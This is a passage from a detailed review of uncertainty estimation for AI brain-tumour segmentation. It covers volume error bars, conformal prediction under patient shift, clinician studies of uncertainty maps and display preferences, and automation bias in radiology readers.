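| Each is tumour or healthy independently of the others | 10.96 to 11.04 ml |
| They form 20 patches of 100, each wholly tumour or wholly healthy | 10.6 to 11.4 ml |
| All are tumour or all are healthy | 10.0 to 12.0 ml |

The three-mask interval is 10.0 to 12.0 ml in every row. Its ends are quantiles of the volume's distribution only if the probabilities of all voxels rise and fall exactly together. In a real tumour, errors along the edge affect runs of neighbouring voxels, so the middle row is probably the most realistic, and the interval should then be too wide.

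Other features of the method make the volume interval too narrow. The method counts a voxel as certain if the 95% range for its tumour probability stays above 0.5, but that range measures uncertainty about the probability, not how likely the label is to be wrong. For example, a voxel whose Beta distribution has the parameters (2, 10) has an average tumour probability of 0.83 and a 95% range of 0.59 to 0.98, so it counts as certain. If the probabilities are calibrated, one in six such voxels is healthy, but the lower end of the volume interval includes them all as tumour.

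The penalty weight λ also affects which voxels count as doubtful. For voxels of which 70% are tumour, the formula of Shen and colleagues gives a range of about 0.39 to 0.89 when λ is 0.1, so the voxels count as doubtful. When λ is 0.01, the range is about 0.60 to 0.78, and they count as certain. The formula is only a rough guide for a Dice-based loss.

Finally, the interval does not account for mistakes that the networks make confidently, such as a small lesion that all five miss. The 93% coverage therefore results from errors in both directions that happened to balance on these scans, and they may not balance on scans from another hospital.

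### How much the 93% proves

The true volume fell inside its interval in 63 of the 68 scans (93%). This is compatible with a real coverage of roughly 84% to 97%. That range should be wider, because some patients contributed several scans, which are not independent.

The mixed ensemble's advantage over the uniform one, 93% against 87%, comes from four scans. Even if the ensembles differed on only those four, chance would produce such a split one time in eight. The Duke results are much stronger evidence for the mixed ensemble, because its intervals contained the true volume for 43 more patients. The mix of designs may explain the advantage, since Guennoun and colleagues saw scans on which the SWIN UNETRs and the DiNTS failed while the SegResNets succeeded, and vice versa.

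The Duke results also show that accurate outlines don't guarantee reliable error bars. The median Dice was as good as at UCSF, but 96 of the 353 true volumes fell outside the mixed ensemble's 95% intervals, which should miss only about 18. Dice can stay high despite a consistent volume error. If an expert marks 10 ml and the network marks 8.7 ml entirely inside that outline, Dice is 0.93 although the volume is 13% too low. A small difference in how the two hospitals' annotators treat the tumour's edge could therefore sharply reduce coverage while barely changing Dice. The team suggests that skull removal, done on the Duke images but not the UCSF ones, also contributed to the poor coverage.

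The paper's abstract cites only the Duke Dice score as evidence that the method generalises. Krigel's UCSF news article, *Can Uncertainty Scores Help Experts Trust AI Brain Tumor Analysis?*, does the same and mentions that the university has applied for a patent on the method. The claim is fair for the outlines, but the error bars did not generalise.

The team also excluded 25 of the original 93 scans from the test because the tumour was smaller than 0.3 cm³, about 8 mm across, arguing that precise volumes are not clinically meaningful at that size. This is reasonable for a single measurement, but a doctor watching for regrowth after surgery may start from a remnant that small. *Segmenting with Confidence*, the study's preprint by Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues, reports that the outlines were already less accurate and more variable for tumours of 0.3 to 1 cm³.

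There is only limited evidence that the uncertainty matches what doctors find difficult. The team showed uncertainty maps for four tumours that a neuroradiologist had rated as difficult, and uncertainty was high where the tumour met a venous sinus or scar tissue. Intervals tended to be wider for difficult tumours overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Four patients followed over time illustrate the use of the intervals. All four had surgery or radiation, after which the tumour volume changed so much that the change was obvious without error bars. A tumour that has grown by 15% in a year would be a harder test.

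For such a case, doctors would also need a rule for comparing two intervals. The team reads overlapping intervals as consistent with stable disease, which is too cautious. Suppose a tumour measures 28 ml in March and 31 ml in June, each with a 95% interval of 2 ml either way. The intervals, 26 to 30 and 29 to 33, overlap. But if the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the difference is √2 times as wide, or 2.8 ml either way, so a change of 3 ml is probably real. If the network makes the same error on both scans, it cancels out in the difference, and even smaller changes could be real.

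Guennoun and colleagues did not measure whether the intervals change what radiologists report or decide, and they leave that to future studies.

### Why repeated measurements are not enough

Running a dropout network many times and measuring how much the volume varies seems a simpler way to get an error bar. Eaton-Rosen, Bragman and colleagues (2018), in *Towards safe deep learning*, tried this on gliomas from BraTS 2017. The 20 volumes they plotted for each patient were so close together that they looked like a single point, and their range was far too small to contain the true volume. This may be because the runs differ more or less independently at each voxel, so the differences cancel out in the sum, as in the first row of the table of doubtful voxels.

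Eaton-Rosen and colleagues assumed full correlation between voxels, as the UCSF method does. At each voxel they sorted the probabilities from 200 runs, then calculated one volume from all the 5th percentiles, another from all the 50th, and so on. They then used patients held back from training to stretch the percentiles until the right share of true volumes fell inside each interval. After this correction, the intervals on the test patients were wider and contained the true volume more often.

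The test set included only a tenth of the 285 patients, and the paper shows the improvement in plots without giving a coverage figure. Eaton-Rosen and colleagues also warn that the correction holds only while new scans resemble those used to fit it.

### Three outlines from one network

Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *TriadNet*, trained one network to draw three outlines, a tight one, a normal one and a generous one. The volumes of the tight and generous outlines give the interval. The network has three output branches, and the training loss for each is one minus the Tversky index,

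TI = TP / (TP + a × FP + b × FN),

where TP is correctly marked tumour, FP is healthy tissue marked as tumour and FN is missed tumour. With a = b = 0.5 this is the Dice score. For the tight outline they set a to 0.8 and b to 0.2, so marking healthy tissue costs four times as much as missing tumour, and the branch learns to mark only what is clear. The generous outline has the weights reversed.

These weights don't produce a 90% interval by themselves, so, as in the earlier study, the team corrected the intervals on held-out patients, moving both ends outwards by the same number of millilitres for every patient. They used 651 BraTS 2021 patients for training, 200 for the correction and 400 for testing. The table compares their network against dropout, whose intervals they rescaled in a similar way. Both methods aimed for 90% coverage.

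| | Dead tissue | Swelling | Enhancing tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, three outlines | 93.4% | 91.6% | 94.2% |
| Coverage, dropout | 95.6% | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Average width, three outlines | 13.7 ml | 30.2 ml | 8.9 ml |
| Average width, dropout | 20.6 ml | 32.0 ml | 10.0 ml |
| Average volume error, three outlines | 3.2 ml | 7.2 ml | 1.8 ml |

After rescaling, dropout reached its target coverage, so its poor coverage in the UCSF study was probably due more to the missing correction than to dropout itself. Lambert and colleagues' network gave narrower intervals than dropout and took 0.6 seconds per scan, against 6.4 for dropout. But an interval that is 8.9 ml wide on average around the enhancing tumour is of little use for detecting growth of a few millilitres. The average also doesn't show the variation between patients, and the fixed correction widens the interval by the same amount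 for a 2 ml tumour as for a 50 ml one.

High coverage is easy to get with wide intervals. *Evidential Deep Learning Ensembles for Uncertainty-Aware Segmentation and Volumetry*, a UCSF thesis, applies the evidential method to diffuse midline gliomas. Its ensemble of nnU-Nets came close to 95% coverage, but the intervals were probably too broad for clinical use. An ensemble of SegResNets offered the best balance between coverage and width.

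### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction turns the correction on held-out patients into a procedure with a mathematical guarantee. Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Conformal Volume Estimation in 3D Medical Images*, applied it to the three-outline network. For each of n calibration patients, whose tumours experts have outlined, the software compares the expert's volume Y with the interval from l to u and calculates a score,

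s = max(l − Y, Y − u).

Each score is the distance by which an interval missed the true volume, and it is negative if the volume was inside. The software sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the allowed share of misses. It then uses this score, q, to correct a new patient's interval from [l, u] to [l − q, u + q].

With 200 calibration patients and a target of 90%, q is the 181st smallest score. If the new patient is just like the calibration patients, their score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than q is 181/201, or 90.05%. This holds for any network, even a badly calibrated or useless one, though a bad network makes q larger and the interval wider.

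The guarantee is an average over patients. *ConRad* (2026), which applies the method to measurements of tumour shape and texture as well as size, points out that it does not hold for each patient or subgroup. If one in seven patients has a small or unusual tumour, and the intervals contain the true volume for only 60% of them but 95% of the rest, the overall coverage is still 90%. A doctor relying on that 90% would trust the interval too much for a patient with a small or unusual tumour.

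Plain conformal intervals also tend to be wide. In *COMPASS*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and Balakrishnan (2025) attribute this to the method treating the network as a black box and adjusting only the final number. In the simplest version of their alternative, the software shifts the network's raw output z at every pixel, once up and once down by the same amount, to produce a larger and a smaller outlined area. The calibration step finds how large this shift must be for the required share of true areas to fall between the two. The area of a sharply bounded lesion barely changes under such a shift, so its interval stays narrow, while a blurred lesion gets a wide one. The method gave narrower intervals than standard ones on skin lesions, polyps, thyroid nodules and bowel tissue, but all of these were 2D images, so its value for brain tumours is untested.

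### When the patients change

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new patient could just as well have been one of the calibration patients. A different hospital or a different mix of diseases breaks this assumption. To measure the effect, Lambert and colleagues calibrated their intervals for 90% coverage on a group with 30% glioblastomas and 70% meningiomas, then tested them on one with 82% glioblastomas and 18% meningiomas.

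| | Dead tissue | Swelling | Enhancing tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, same mix | 90.4% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Coverage, changed mix | 80.2% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| Coverage, changed mix, reweighted by tumour type | 89.5% | 89.6% | 87.3% |
| Average width, changed mix | 6.2 ml | 26.2 ml | 7.0 ml |
| Average width, changed mix, reweighted | 13.0 ml | 39.7 ml | 9.0 ml |

The guarantee held almost exactly when the mix stayed the same but failed when it changed, with intervals missing the true volume about twice as often as they should. The Dice score for swelling fell only from 0.81 to 0.80, so here too the failure could not be detected from the quality of the outlines.

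Reweighting gives more influence to the calibration patients who resemble the new ones. In this experiment, each glioblastoma would get a weight of about 2.7 (0.82/0.30) and each meningioma about 0.26 (0.18/0.70). This restored most of the coverage, but doubled the average width of the interval for dead tissue. A hospital may not know which characteristic has changed, so the team also trained a simple classifier to tell new scans from calibration scans by the network's internal features, and derived the weights from it. Coverage then reached 86% to 89%. The classifier requires a batch of scans from the new hospital, but these don't need expert outlines. The weights become unstable if the new scans differ too much from the calibration scans.

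Alijani, Aghaee Meibodi and Najjaran (2026), in *Quantifying Volumetric Risk*, tested the idea across institutions, calibrating on 66 BraTS 2020 patients and testing on 73 from other hospitals. Without reweighting, 90% intervals covered 85% of the true volumes for dead tissue, 78% for swelling and 97% for enhancing tumour. Their own method reweights the patients, corrects the two ends of the interval separately, and widens the interval further for tissues that the network often gets wrong. It covered 66 of 73 volumes, or 90.4%, for each of the three tissues. With so few patients, the real coverage could be anywhere from 81% to 96%, and all the results come from a single split of the patients. The guarantee also requires the true weights, which Alijani and colleagues could only estimate.

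Reweighting cannot correct for differences in how experts at each hospital outline tumours. It adjusts for how common each kind of scan is, and assumes that the same scan would get the same outline everywhere. If annotators at Duke include more of the tumour's edge than those at UCSF, the volume for every UCSF calibration patient is too small by Duke's standard, whatever weight that patient is given.

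A hospital could avoid both problems by calibrating the intervals on its own patients, with tumours outlined by its own experts. A 95% interval needs at least 19 patients. With 19, the correction equals the largest miss, so one badly outlined tumour could make every later interval very wide. With 100, it equals the fifth largest, so a single failure has much less effect. The hospital would have to repeat the work when it changed its scanner or software. The 353 outlined Duke patients would have been enough to test this, but Guennoun and colleagues report the coverage there without any such correction.

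## What do clinicians do differently when they see an uncertainty map?

No published study appears to have measured how clinicians check or correct a brain tumour outline when they can see an uncertainty map. The closest experiments come from radiotherapy of the pelvis, and a few smaller studies cover the lung and the head and neck. In a study of prostate cancer, oncologists with a map worked faster and changed less of the AI's outline, but they always had the map the second time they edited the same patients. A later study of rectal cancer balanced the order of editing with and without the map, and the map made no difference to editing time. Neither study used outlines with known mistakes, so their results cannot show whether a map helps clinicians catch errors.

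### What brain specialists have tested

Giffard, Jannin and Baxter (2026), in *Interactive deep-learning based interface for brain tumour segmentation*, describe an interactive program for outlining brain tumours, which they believe is the first that experts have tried in a user study. A neurosurgeon and a neuroradiologist each used it on scans from two glioma patients. The program draws an outline automatically, and users can redraw parts of it with a brush or lasso. It does not display uncertainty.

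One participant accepted both outlines unchanged, after 97 and 112 seconds. The other removed 22 voxels from the first patient's outline. On the second patient's outline, this participant spent almost seven minutes with the brush, added 806 voxels of swelling and used the lasso 64 times. Giffard and colleagues have not yet reported how accurate the automatic outlines were, so one participant may have overlooked an error, or the other may have redrawn an edge that was already acceptable.

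The participants also said that total tumour volume mattered more to them than the separate tissue labels, and that they often need an outline within seconds, while the patient is in the room. A single warning or an error bar on the volume would probably suit them better than a colour map they have to read slice by slice.

In *Toward uncertainty-aware manual delineation of brain tumours*, Baumgartner, Laslo and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye and mouse movements of 36 radiology professionals who outlined childhood brain tumours by hand on single slices, without seeing an AI outline or an uncertainty map. The team also used altered copies of the scans to calculate a network's uncertainty for the same slices, and found no consistent relation between that uncertainty and how far the participants' outlines differed. Most participants had little practice, and the average self-rating for segmentation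 was 2.2 out of 5. By contrast, the specialists in the study by Hoebel and colleagues disagreed most on the outlines where the network was most uncertain.

The team also surveyed 18 medical professionals in Switzerland, who gave notes on the uncertainty of a manual outline a median usefulness rating of 8 out of 10. Of those surveyed, 61% said such notes could increase their trust in automatic outlines, though more trust is an improvement only if those outlines are accurate.

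Neurosurgeons have taken part in two larger experiments on related tasks, though neither involved a tumour outline. Siddiqui, Brouwers and colleagues (2025) used an online questionnaire to show neurosurgeons the uncertainty of computed nerve-fibre pathways, and found that seeing it influenced their decisions (*Effect of White Matter Uncertainty Visualization in Neurosurgical Decision-Making*). In a study by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded gliomas with AI help (*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*). Kallehauge and colleagues, who outlined healthy brain structures for radiotherapy, leave it to future studies to test whether uncertainty maps direct clinicians to the regions that need correction.

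### Four oncologists and 35 prostate patients

Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, describe their experiment as the first to assess how uncertainty maps affect oncologists in a clinical setting. Using MRI scans of 434 prostate cancer patients from a hospital in Lund, Sweden, they trained ten nnU-Nets to outline the prostate, which radiotherapy has to cover, and ten to outline the rectum, which it should spare.

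At each voxel, the map showed the standard deviation of the ten networks' probabilities. The colours ran from blue for 0, where all networks agreed, to red for 0.5, about the largest disagreement possible. The map showed only disagreement, so an area where all ten networks were equally unsure would also be blue.

Four oncologists with 7 to 18 years of experience reviewed the automatic tumour outlines for 35 other patients. They rated the quality of each outline, edited it as they would in the clinic, and rated their confidence in the result. At least four weeks after finishing, they repeated the task from the same unedited outlines, this time with the uncertainty map laid over the scan.

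| Oncologist | Median time without the map | Time saved with the map | Confidence in the final prostate outline | Found the map helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 min (own estimate) | None (own estimate) | No clear change | Yes |
| C | 4.5 min | 0.7 min (15%) | No clear change | Yes |
| D | 7.0 min | 1.0 min (14%) | Lower | No |
| E | 6.0 min | 2.0 min (33%) | Higher | Yes |

The automatic outlines were already good, with a median Dice of 0.97 to 0.99 between the automatic and edited versions in the first session. With the uncertainty map, all four oncologists changed fewer voxels of the prostate outline. Where the standard deviation was below 0.1, the number of edits fell by half. Edits to the rectum showed no clear trend.

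The biggest change was in the areas that the map showed as certain, where the oncologists edited less, although the team had expected them to concentrate on the uncertain areas. Although they edited less, the oncologists as a group rated themselves slightly less confident in their final prostate outlines when they had the map (0.44 on a scale where 0.5 means no change). Rogowski and colleagues consider this difference too small to matter clinically. The team describe oncologist D as the most influenced by the map, although D did not find it helpful.

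In two patients, the map may have changed what the oncologist drew. Oncologist B redrew much of one prostate without the map (Dice 0.91 with the AI's outline) but left it almost unchanged with the map (0.98). With the map, oncologist E added a highly uncertain region to another patient's rectum outline that E had left out the first time. We can't tell which versions were better, because the team compared the edited outlines with the AI's and not with an independent reference.

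### Separating the map from the repetition

In *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation* (Maruccio, Simões and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians edited outlines of the treatment target in rectal cancer, mainly the fatty tissue around the rectum, for ten patients. They did this twice, two months apart, and each time had a map for five of the ten patients. This design let the researchers separate the effect of the map from the effect of doing the task twice. Three of the researchers had also worked on the prostate study.

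The clinicians were told that the outlines came from an AI, but no AI took part. Five experts had drawn outlines for each patient in an earlier study. The researchers picked one of the five outlines at random, presented it as the AI's, and turned the differences among the five into an "AI uncertainty map". The map was meaningful because it marked places where experts really do differ.

Clinicians took a median of 4.2 minutes to edit with the map and 4.1 without, according to the team's abstract in *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), from the annual congress of ESTRO, the European radiotherapy society. The amount of editing was also similar. But between the first and second sessions, the median time fell from 6.2 to 3.4 minutes, and the team's measure of how much outline the clinicians redrew fell from 3.0 to 1.1.

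| | Rogowski and colleagues | Maruccio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 4 | 6 |
| Patients | 35 | 10 |
| Outline to edit | Drawn by an AI | Drawn by an expert, presented as an AI's |
| What the map showed | Disagreement among ten networks | Disagreement among five experts |
| When clinicians had the map | Always in the second session | For half the patients in each session |
| Time saved with the map | 14% to 33% for three oncologists | None |
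| Time saved in the second session | Not separable from the map's effect | 45% |

Maruccio and colleagues found that editing time fell by 45% in the second session, even though they had removed the map. If they had kept it, they might have credited it with the saving. The time savings in the prostate study were smaller, so repetition alone could account for them.

Some of the evidence still suggests that the map, rather than repetition, reduced edits. Repetition should have reduced edits to the rectum as well as the prostate, but Rogowski and colleagues saw a clear fall only for the prostate. Their oncologists had also reviewed 35 patients rather than ten, so they probably remembered fewer of them. The halving of edits in low-uncertainty areas is harder to interpret, because if most edits were in those areas to begin with, a general loss of interest in small corrections would also have reduced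 edits there.

The rectal study is also too small to rule out a modest time saving. It compared 60 outlines edited with a map to 60 edited without one. If the reported spread of 3.3 minutes is a standard deviation, chance could easily shift the difference between the two groups by about 1.2 minutes, so the study could have missed a saving of 0.7 or 1.0 minutes, like those of oncologists C and D. I think the safest reading is that a map saves little time on outlines that are already good, and that nobody has yet shown that it saves any.

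In interviews, the six clinicians said that workload, mood, memory and the influence of the outline they were shown affected their editing decisions more than the map did. They had limited trust in the map and used it mainly to confirm what they already thought. But they thought uncertainty maps might be useful for poor outlines if they could come to trust the maps.

### Saved effort or misplaced trust

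An oncologist who edits less when the map is blue may be skipping pointless corrections or overlooking real mistakes, and a count of edits cannot show which. Overlooking mistakes in this way is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Suppose an oncologist without a map makes 100 edits in the low-uncertainty areas. Ninety are trivial, moving the outline by no more than two doctors' outlines would differ, and ten correct real mistakes. With the map, the oncologist makes 50 edits. If the 50 skipped edits were all trivial, the patient loses nothing. If the oncologist skipped half of each kind, five real mistakes remain in the outline. The study's results would be the same in both cases.

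Rogowski and colleagues acknowledge that their oncologists may have relied too much on the automatic outlines. They add that greater reliance helps only if the network learned from outlines that match local practice, as theirs did. Their oncologists also raised the concern that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured area. To test for over-reliance, researchers would have to include outlines with known errors, some where the map shows high uncertainty and some where it shows none, and count how many of each kind clinicians correct with and without the map.

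That concern is more serious for brain tumours than for the prostate. A patient has one prostate, always in about the same place, so a network is unlikely to miss it altogether. Brain tumours can have several separate sites, and if every network misses a small lesion, the map is blank there. A radiologist who reacted to blank areas as the four oncologists apparently did would look least carefully where such a lesion lies.

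However, a map could flag more errors in brain tumours, because automatic outlines of treated gliomas are much less accurate than the prostate outlines in Lund. The clinicians in the rectal study thought that maps might help with poor outlines, but neither pelvic study included many. We therefore can't tell from the pelvic results whether a map would help or harm someone checking a brain tumour outline.

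### Colour maps, flags and bands

The effect of a map may also depend on how the software displays it. In *Quantifying and visualising uncertainty in deep learning-based segmentation for radiation therapy*, Huet-Dastarac, van Acht and colleagues (2024) asked 16 radiation oncologists and radiation therapists at four Dutch and Belgian centres to score ten kinds of display. All four centres already used AI outlines, but most participants had not heard of uncertainty estimation before. The table gives the average overall score, from 0 to 5, for seven of the displays.

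| Display | Score |
|---|---|
| Outline coloured green where the model is confident and red where it is not | 3.87 |
| One green or red light for the whole structure | 3.23 |
| Outline coloured on a continuous scale | 3.20 |
| Continuous colour map that also covers the area around the outline | 3.11 |
| Green or red light for each slice, with lines showing the radiation dose | 1.79 |
| Percentage for each slice | 1.77 |
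| Percentage for the whole structure | 1.73 |

Many participants said they have a "binary mind". They worried that colleagues would interpret the same percentage differently unless everyone agreed on a threshold, which would reduce the percentage to a red or green light anyway. They also expected the continuous displays to require more training. Several groups suggested showing one light for the whole structure, and adding a coloured outline only if the light is red. This would suit a department that uses a scan-level score to decide which outlines to review.

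Some participants wanted the light to stay green if the doubtful part of the outline would not affect the dose to the patient. Kamath, Willmann and colleagues found that specialists often cannot judge this by eye for brain tumours.

These scores are opinions about drawings and written descriptions, not results from real patients. Some participants discussed the displays with one another, and whole centres sometimes gave extreme scores. The favourite display also has a drawback for brain tumours that the study did not consider. It only colours the outline the network has drawn, so it shows nothing where the network has missed a lesion. A map that covers the surrounding tissue could at least mark a missed lesion if the network had assigned it a small probability of tumour.

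Clinicians elsewhere have preferred continuous colours. De Biase, Ziegfeld and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed outline of head-and-neck tumours with an interactive tumour probability map. According to a summary by Rogowski and colleagues, oncologists liked a rainbow colour scale, found the map intuitive and time-saving, and preferred it to a single outline. Ziegfeld (2022) designed the interface after interviews and user tests at the University Medical Center Groningen, where clinicians wanted the AI to propose an outline for them to review and edit.

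An interactive probability map lets an oncologist choose a more generous outline where missing tumour would do serious harm, but only if the probabilities are calibrated. A confidence band is simpler. The software draws an inner and an outer line, and the true edge should lie between them. The review *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) describes how Balagopal and colleagues used dropout to draw 95% bands around the area to treat after prostate removal, where no edge is visible on the scan because the organ is gone. The review argues that a single outline can hide such ambiguity and bias the people who check it. A surgical cavity in the brain poses a similar problem, since doctors also treat a margin of surrounding tissue that may contain tumour they cannot see.

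The choice between a flag and a continuous scale may affect how people judge the AI as well as how convenient the display is. In *Shades of Uncertainty* (2026), 37 members of the public and ten experts in neuroimaging and neurology saw AI predictions about Alzheimer's disease, with uncertainty shown either as a flag or as a colour of varying strength. The varying colour helped people recognise the model's limitations, while the flag made them more confident in the moment. Clinicians may therefore prefer the display that is less likely to make them doubt the AI, though nobody has compared the two on a segmentation task with known errors.

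In *Clinical assessment of deep learning-based uncertainty maps in lung cancer segmentation* (Maruccio, Eppinga and colleagues, 2024), a radiation oncologist assessed dropout uncertainty maps of lung tumours on CT. The oncologist's opinion correlated strongly with the average uncertainty, and the maps flagged outlines that were too large or too small. This is encouraging, but the study relied on one person's opinion of the maps and did not compare outlines edited with and without them.

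### Correcting only the flagged regions

Clinicians take between several minutes and an hour to check an automatic outline, according to Chaves de Plaza (2022), who describes interviews and observations at two Dutch treatment centres. An uncertainty map saves little of this time if they still have to inspect every slice. Some researchers therefore propose that the software turn the map into a short list of regions to correct, and that clinicians correct only those.

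The areas highlighted for review depend heavily on the uncertainty method and the threshold. *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net* (2026) shows example slices with only the most uncertain 0.5%, 1% or 2% of the volume highlighted. With a deep ensemble, the 0.5% threshold highlighted mainly the edge of the outline. At 1%, the highlighting spread through the inside of the outline and only weakly marked the areas that the network had missed. Calibrating the probabilities and averaging predictions over altered copies of the scan and several saved versions of the network produced more useful maps.

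Eek, van Aalst and colleagues (2026), in *Potential of semi-automated uncertainty-guided segmentation to reduce editing effort*, simulated clinicians correcting only the uncertain parts of a segmentation, using MRI scans of ten prostate cancer patients. They replaced every voxel above an uncertainty threshold with the expert's label, as if a clinician had corrected it perfectly. With a threshold of 0.8, Dice rose from 0.80 to 0.87, the length of outline that still needed redrawing halved, and the error in the radiation dose to the target fell by about half. Lower thresholds improved dose accuracy only slightly more.

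Hart, Yahya and Eldaly (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Handshake*, ran the most relevant simulation, because it involved gliomas. Their program works in five steps:

1. An nnU-Net segments the scan in its normal orientation and in three mirrored ones, and the program calculates the entropy of the average.
2. If the outline has fewer than 1,000 voxels or more than four separate pieces, the program sends the whole scan for manual outlining.
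3. It deletes any piece of tumour core that does not touch an area of swelling.
4. It searches outside the main tumour for clusters of 20 to 5,000 voxels whose tumour probability stands out from the background, and flags them for review.
5. It flags bands along the edge of the tumour until it has used up a review budget of 5% to 25% of the tumour's volume, with larger budgets for irregular shapes.

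Step 4 could catch small second lesions, which most uncertainty scores don't flag. Step 3 would also delete a real lesion that has no surrounding swelling, and no clinician would see the deletion.

The researchers tested the program on 362 patients from a hospital that had not contributed training data. A simulated clinician corrected the labels of all flagged voxels. The median workload was 11.3% of the tumour's volume. The table compares the result with that of Eek and colleagues. The last column shows what share of the gap between the original Dice score and a perfect score of 1 the corrections closed.

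| | Patients | Dice before | Dice after | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, Eek and colleagues | 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 35% |
| Whole tumour, Hart and colleagues | 362 | 0.891 | 0.914 | 21% |
| Tumour core, Hart and colleagues | 362 | 0.286 | 0.356 | 10% |

Even a clinician who corrected every flagged voxel perfectly would therefore have left most of the errors in place. The worst boundary error for the whole tumour stayed at 109 mm after the corrections. The core outlines were very poor to begin with, and correcting the flagged voxels barely improved them.

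Hart and colleagues also report a much better result on 187 patients from BraTS 2023. Using an evidential network, they raised Dice from 0.943 to 0.990 with a workload of only 1.58% of the tumour volume. Correcting that few voxels can typically raise a Dice of 0.943 by less than 0.01, so most of the gain must have come from something else. The evidential network may have drawn a better outline than the baseline before any correction.

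Hart and colleagues call their results an upper limit, since real clinicians get tired and disagree with one another. The simulation also assumes that clinicians correct only the flagged regions. The four oncologists in the prostate study still made edits where uncertainty was low, although fewer than before. Those edits could catch errors the map missed, but they also mean that flagging would save less work than the simulations suggest.

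*Uncertainty-Aware Correction and Language-Guided Refinement for Brain Tumor Segmentation in MRI* (Ali, Mian and colleagues, 2026) describes software that picks the 128 blocks of 8 × 8 × 8 voxels with the highest average entropy. The clinician names the correct tissue for each block instead of redrawing an edge, and the software then adjusts the outline. The experiments used a program in place of a clinician. A real clinician could take longer to label 128 blocks than to correct the outline by hand. With 1 mm voxels, the blocks would cover 66 ml, more than the volume of many tumours.

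A shorter list would have to leave out errors that make no difference to the patient. Ruckli, Roesler and colleagues (2026) tried this on MRI scans of the hip in *Automated error localisation and correction techniques for deep-learning-based segmentation*. They divided each scan into small regions that follow visible structures, and ranked the regions by their uncertainty and by how much an error there would change measurements such as cartilage thickness. Simulated correction of 50 regions cut the average error in these measurements by about half. For a brain tumour, software could rank regions by their effect on the tumour volume or on the radiation dose to the optic nerves, but no one appears to have tested this with clinicians.

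### What software in clinics shows

Huet-Dastarac and colleagues suggest that one obstacle to using AI outlines in the clinic is that current commercial programs don't show how uncertain each patient's outline is. Two years later, Maruccio and colleagues wrote that clinics still don't routinely use uncertainty maps.

Adding an uncertainty map to clinical software can be awkward. In the prostate study, Rogowski and colleagues used Eclipse, the planning software their oncologists already worked with. To display the map there, they saved it in the format of a PET scan, a type of image that Eclipse can lay over an MRI scan in colour. They also had to insert a small block with the value 0.5 at the bottom of every slice, so that the same colour would mean the same uncertainty for every patient.

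## Do confidence scores improve readers' decisions elsewhere in radiology?

In the largest experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, and seeing an AI's probabilities did not improve their diagnoses on average. Using the score to choose which exams radiologists read looks more promising. In a test on archived mammograms, an AI decided the exams it scored with high confidence and radiologists decided the rest. This spared the radiologists 38% of the exams and hardly changed the number of cancers found.

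Diagnosis studies are informative here because most of them have a known right answer. A biopsy shows whether a prostate contains cancer, and tissue from surgery shows the grade of a glioma. Researchers can therefore count the errors an AI helps a reader correct and the errors it causes. They could count neither in the radiotherapy editing studies, which had no independent reference. The chest X-ray evidence is weaker because many findings in the chest have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgement of five specialists.

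Diagnosis differs from editing an outline. It is often a choice between two answers, so a reader who rejects the AI's answer already knows the alternative, whereas a clinician who rejects part of an outline still has to decide where the edge belongs. A reader can also make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but a clinician who edits an outline sees the AI's version from the start. Outlines, unlike diagnoses, can be slightly wrong, and a slight error may not harm the patient.

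### Three conditions for a score to help

A score that a reader sees can correct an AI's mistake only if three things happen:

1. The score is low when the AI is wrong.
2. The reader acts on the low score and reconsiders the case.
3. The reader then finds the right answer.

Losses at each step compound. Suppose an AI misreads 100 of 1,000 cases, and readers accept its answer unless a low confidence score makes them reconsider.

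| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 900 |
| Score is low | 70 | 150 |
| Reader reconsiders | 42 | 90 |
| Reader ends with the right answer | 29 | 72 |
| Effect of the score | 29 errors caught | 18 errors induced |

The score flags 70 of the 100 errors, but the total falls only to 89. Real studies have found failures at every step.

### Errors that come without a warning

AuntMinnie's news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial program that marks suspicious areas and scores them from 0 to 100. The program displayed a mark only if the score was at least 10. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked harmless tissue in another 14.

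On the 14 cancers the program missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to between five and six. Readers seem to have taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. A blank area on an uncertainty map could have the same effect on someone checking a brain scan for a second tumour.

The readers' eye movements changed much less than their decisions. They made 0.44 fixations per second on these cases instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Some readers may therefore have looked at the images almost as thoroughly as before but become more willing to call them normal.

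Where the program had marked harmless tissue, the readers' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly passed, rose from 21% without the program to 39% with it. Six of the ten readers marked one normal mammogram as suspicious without AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores on the program's marks (35, 35 and 10) reassured them. However, both the lower sensitivity and the higher specificity would also appear if readers simply recalled fewer women in the second session. Their sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the program marked correctly would help to separate these explanations.

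### Readers who ignore the AI and readers who follow it

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, asked eight radiologists to diagnose prostate cancer on MRI with the help of an nnU-Net. Biopsies had established the correct diagnosis for every test case. The network gave a yes-or-no answer and outlined any suspected cancer, but gave no confidence score. Each radiologist diagnosed 75 cases, saw the network's answer to each, and could then change their own.

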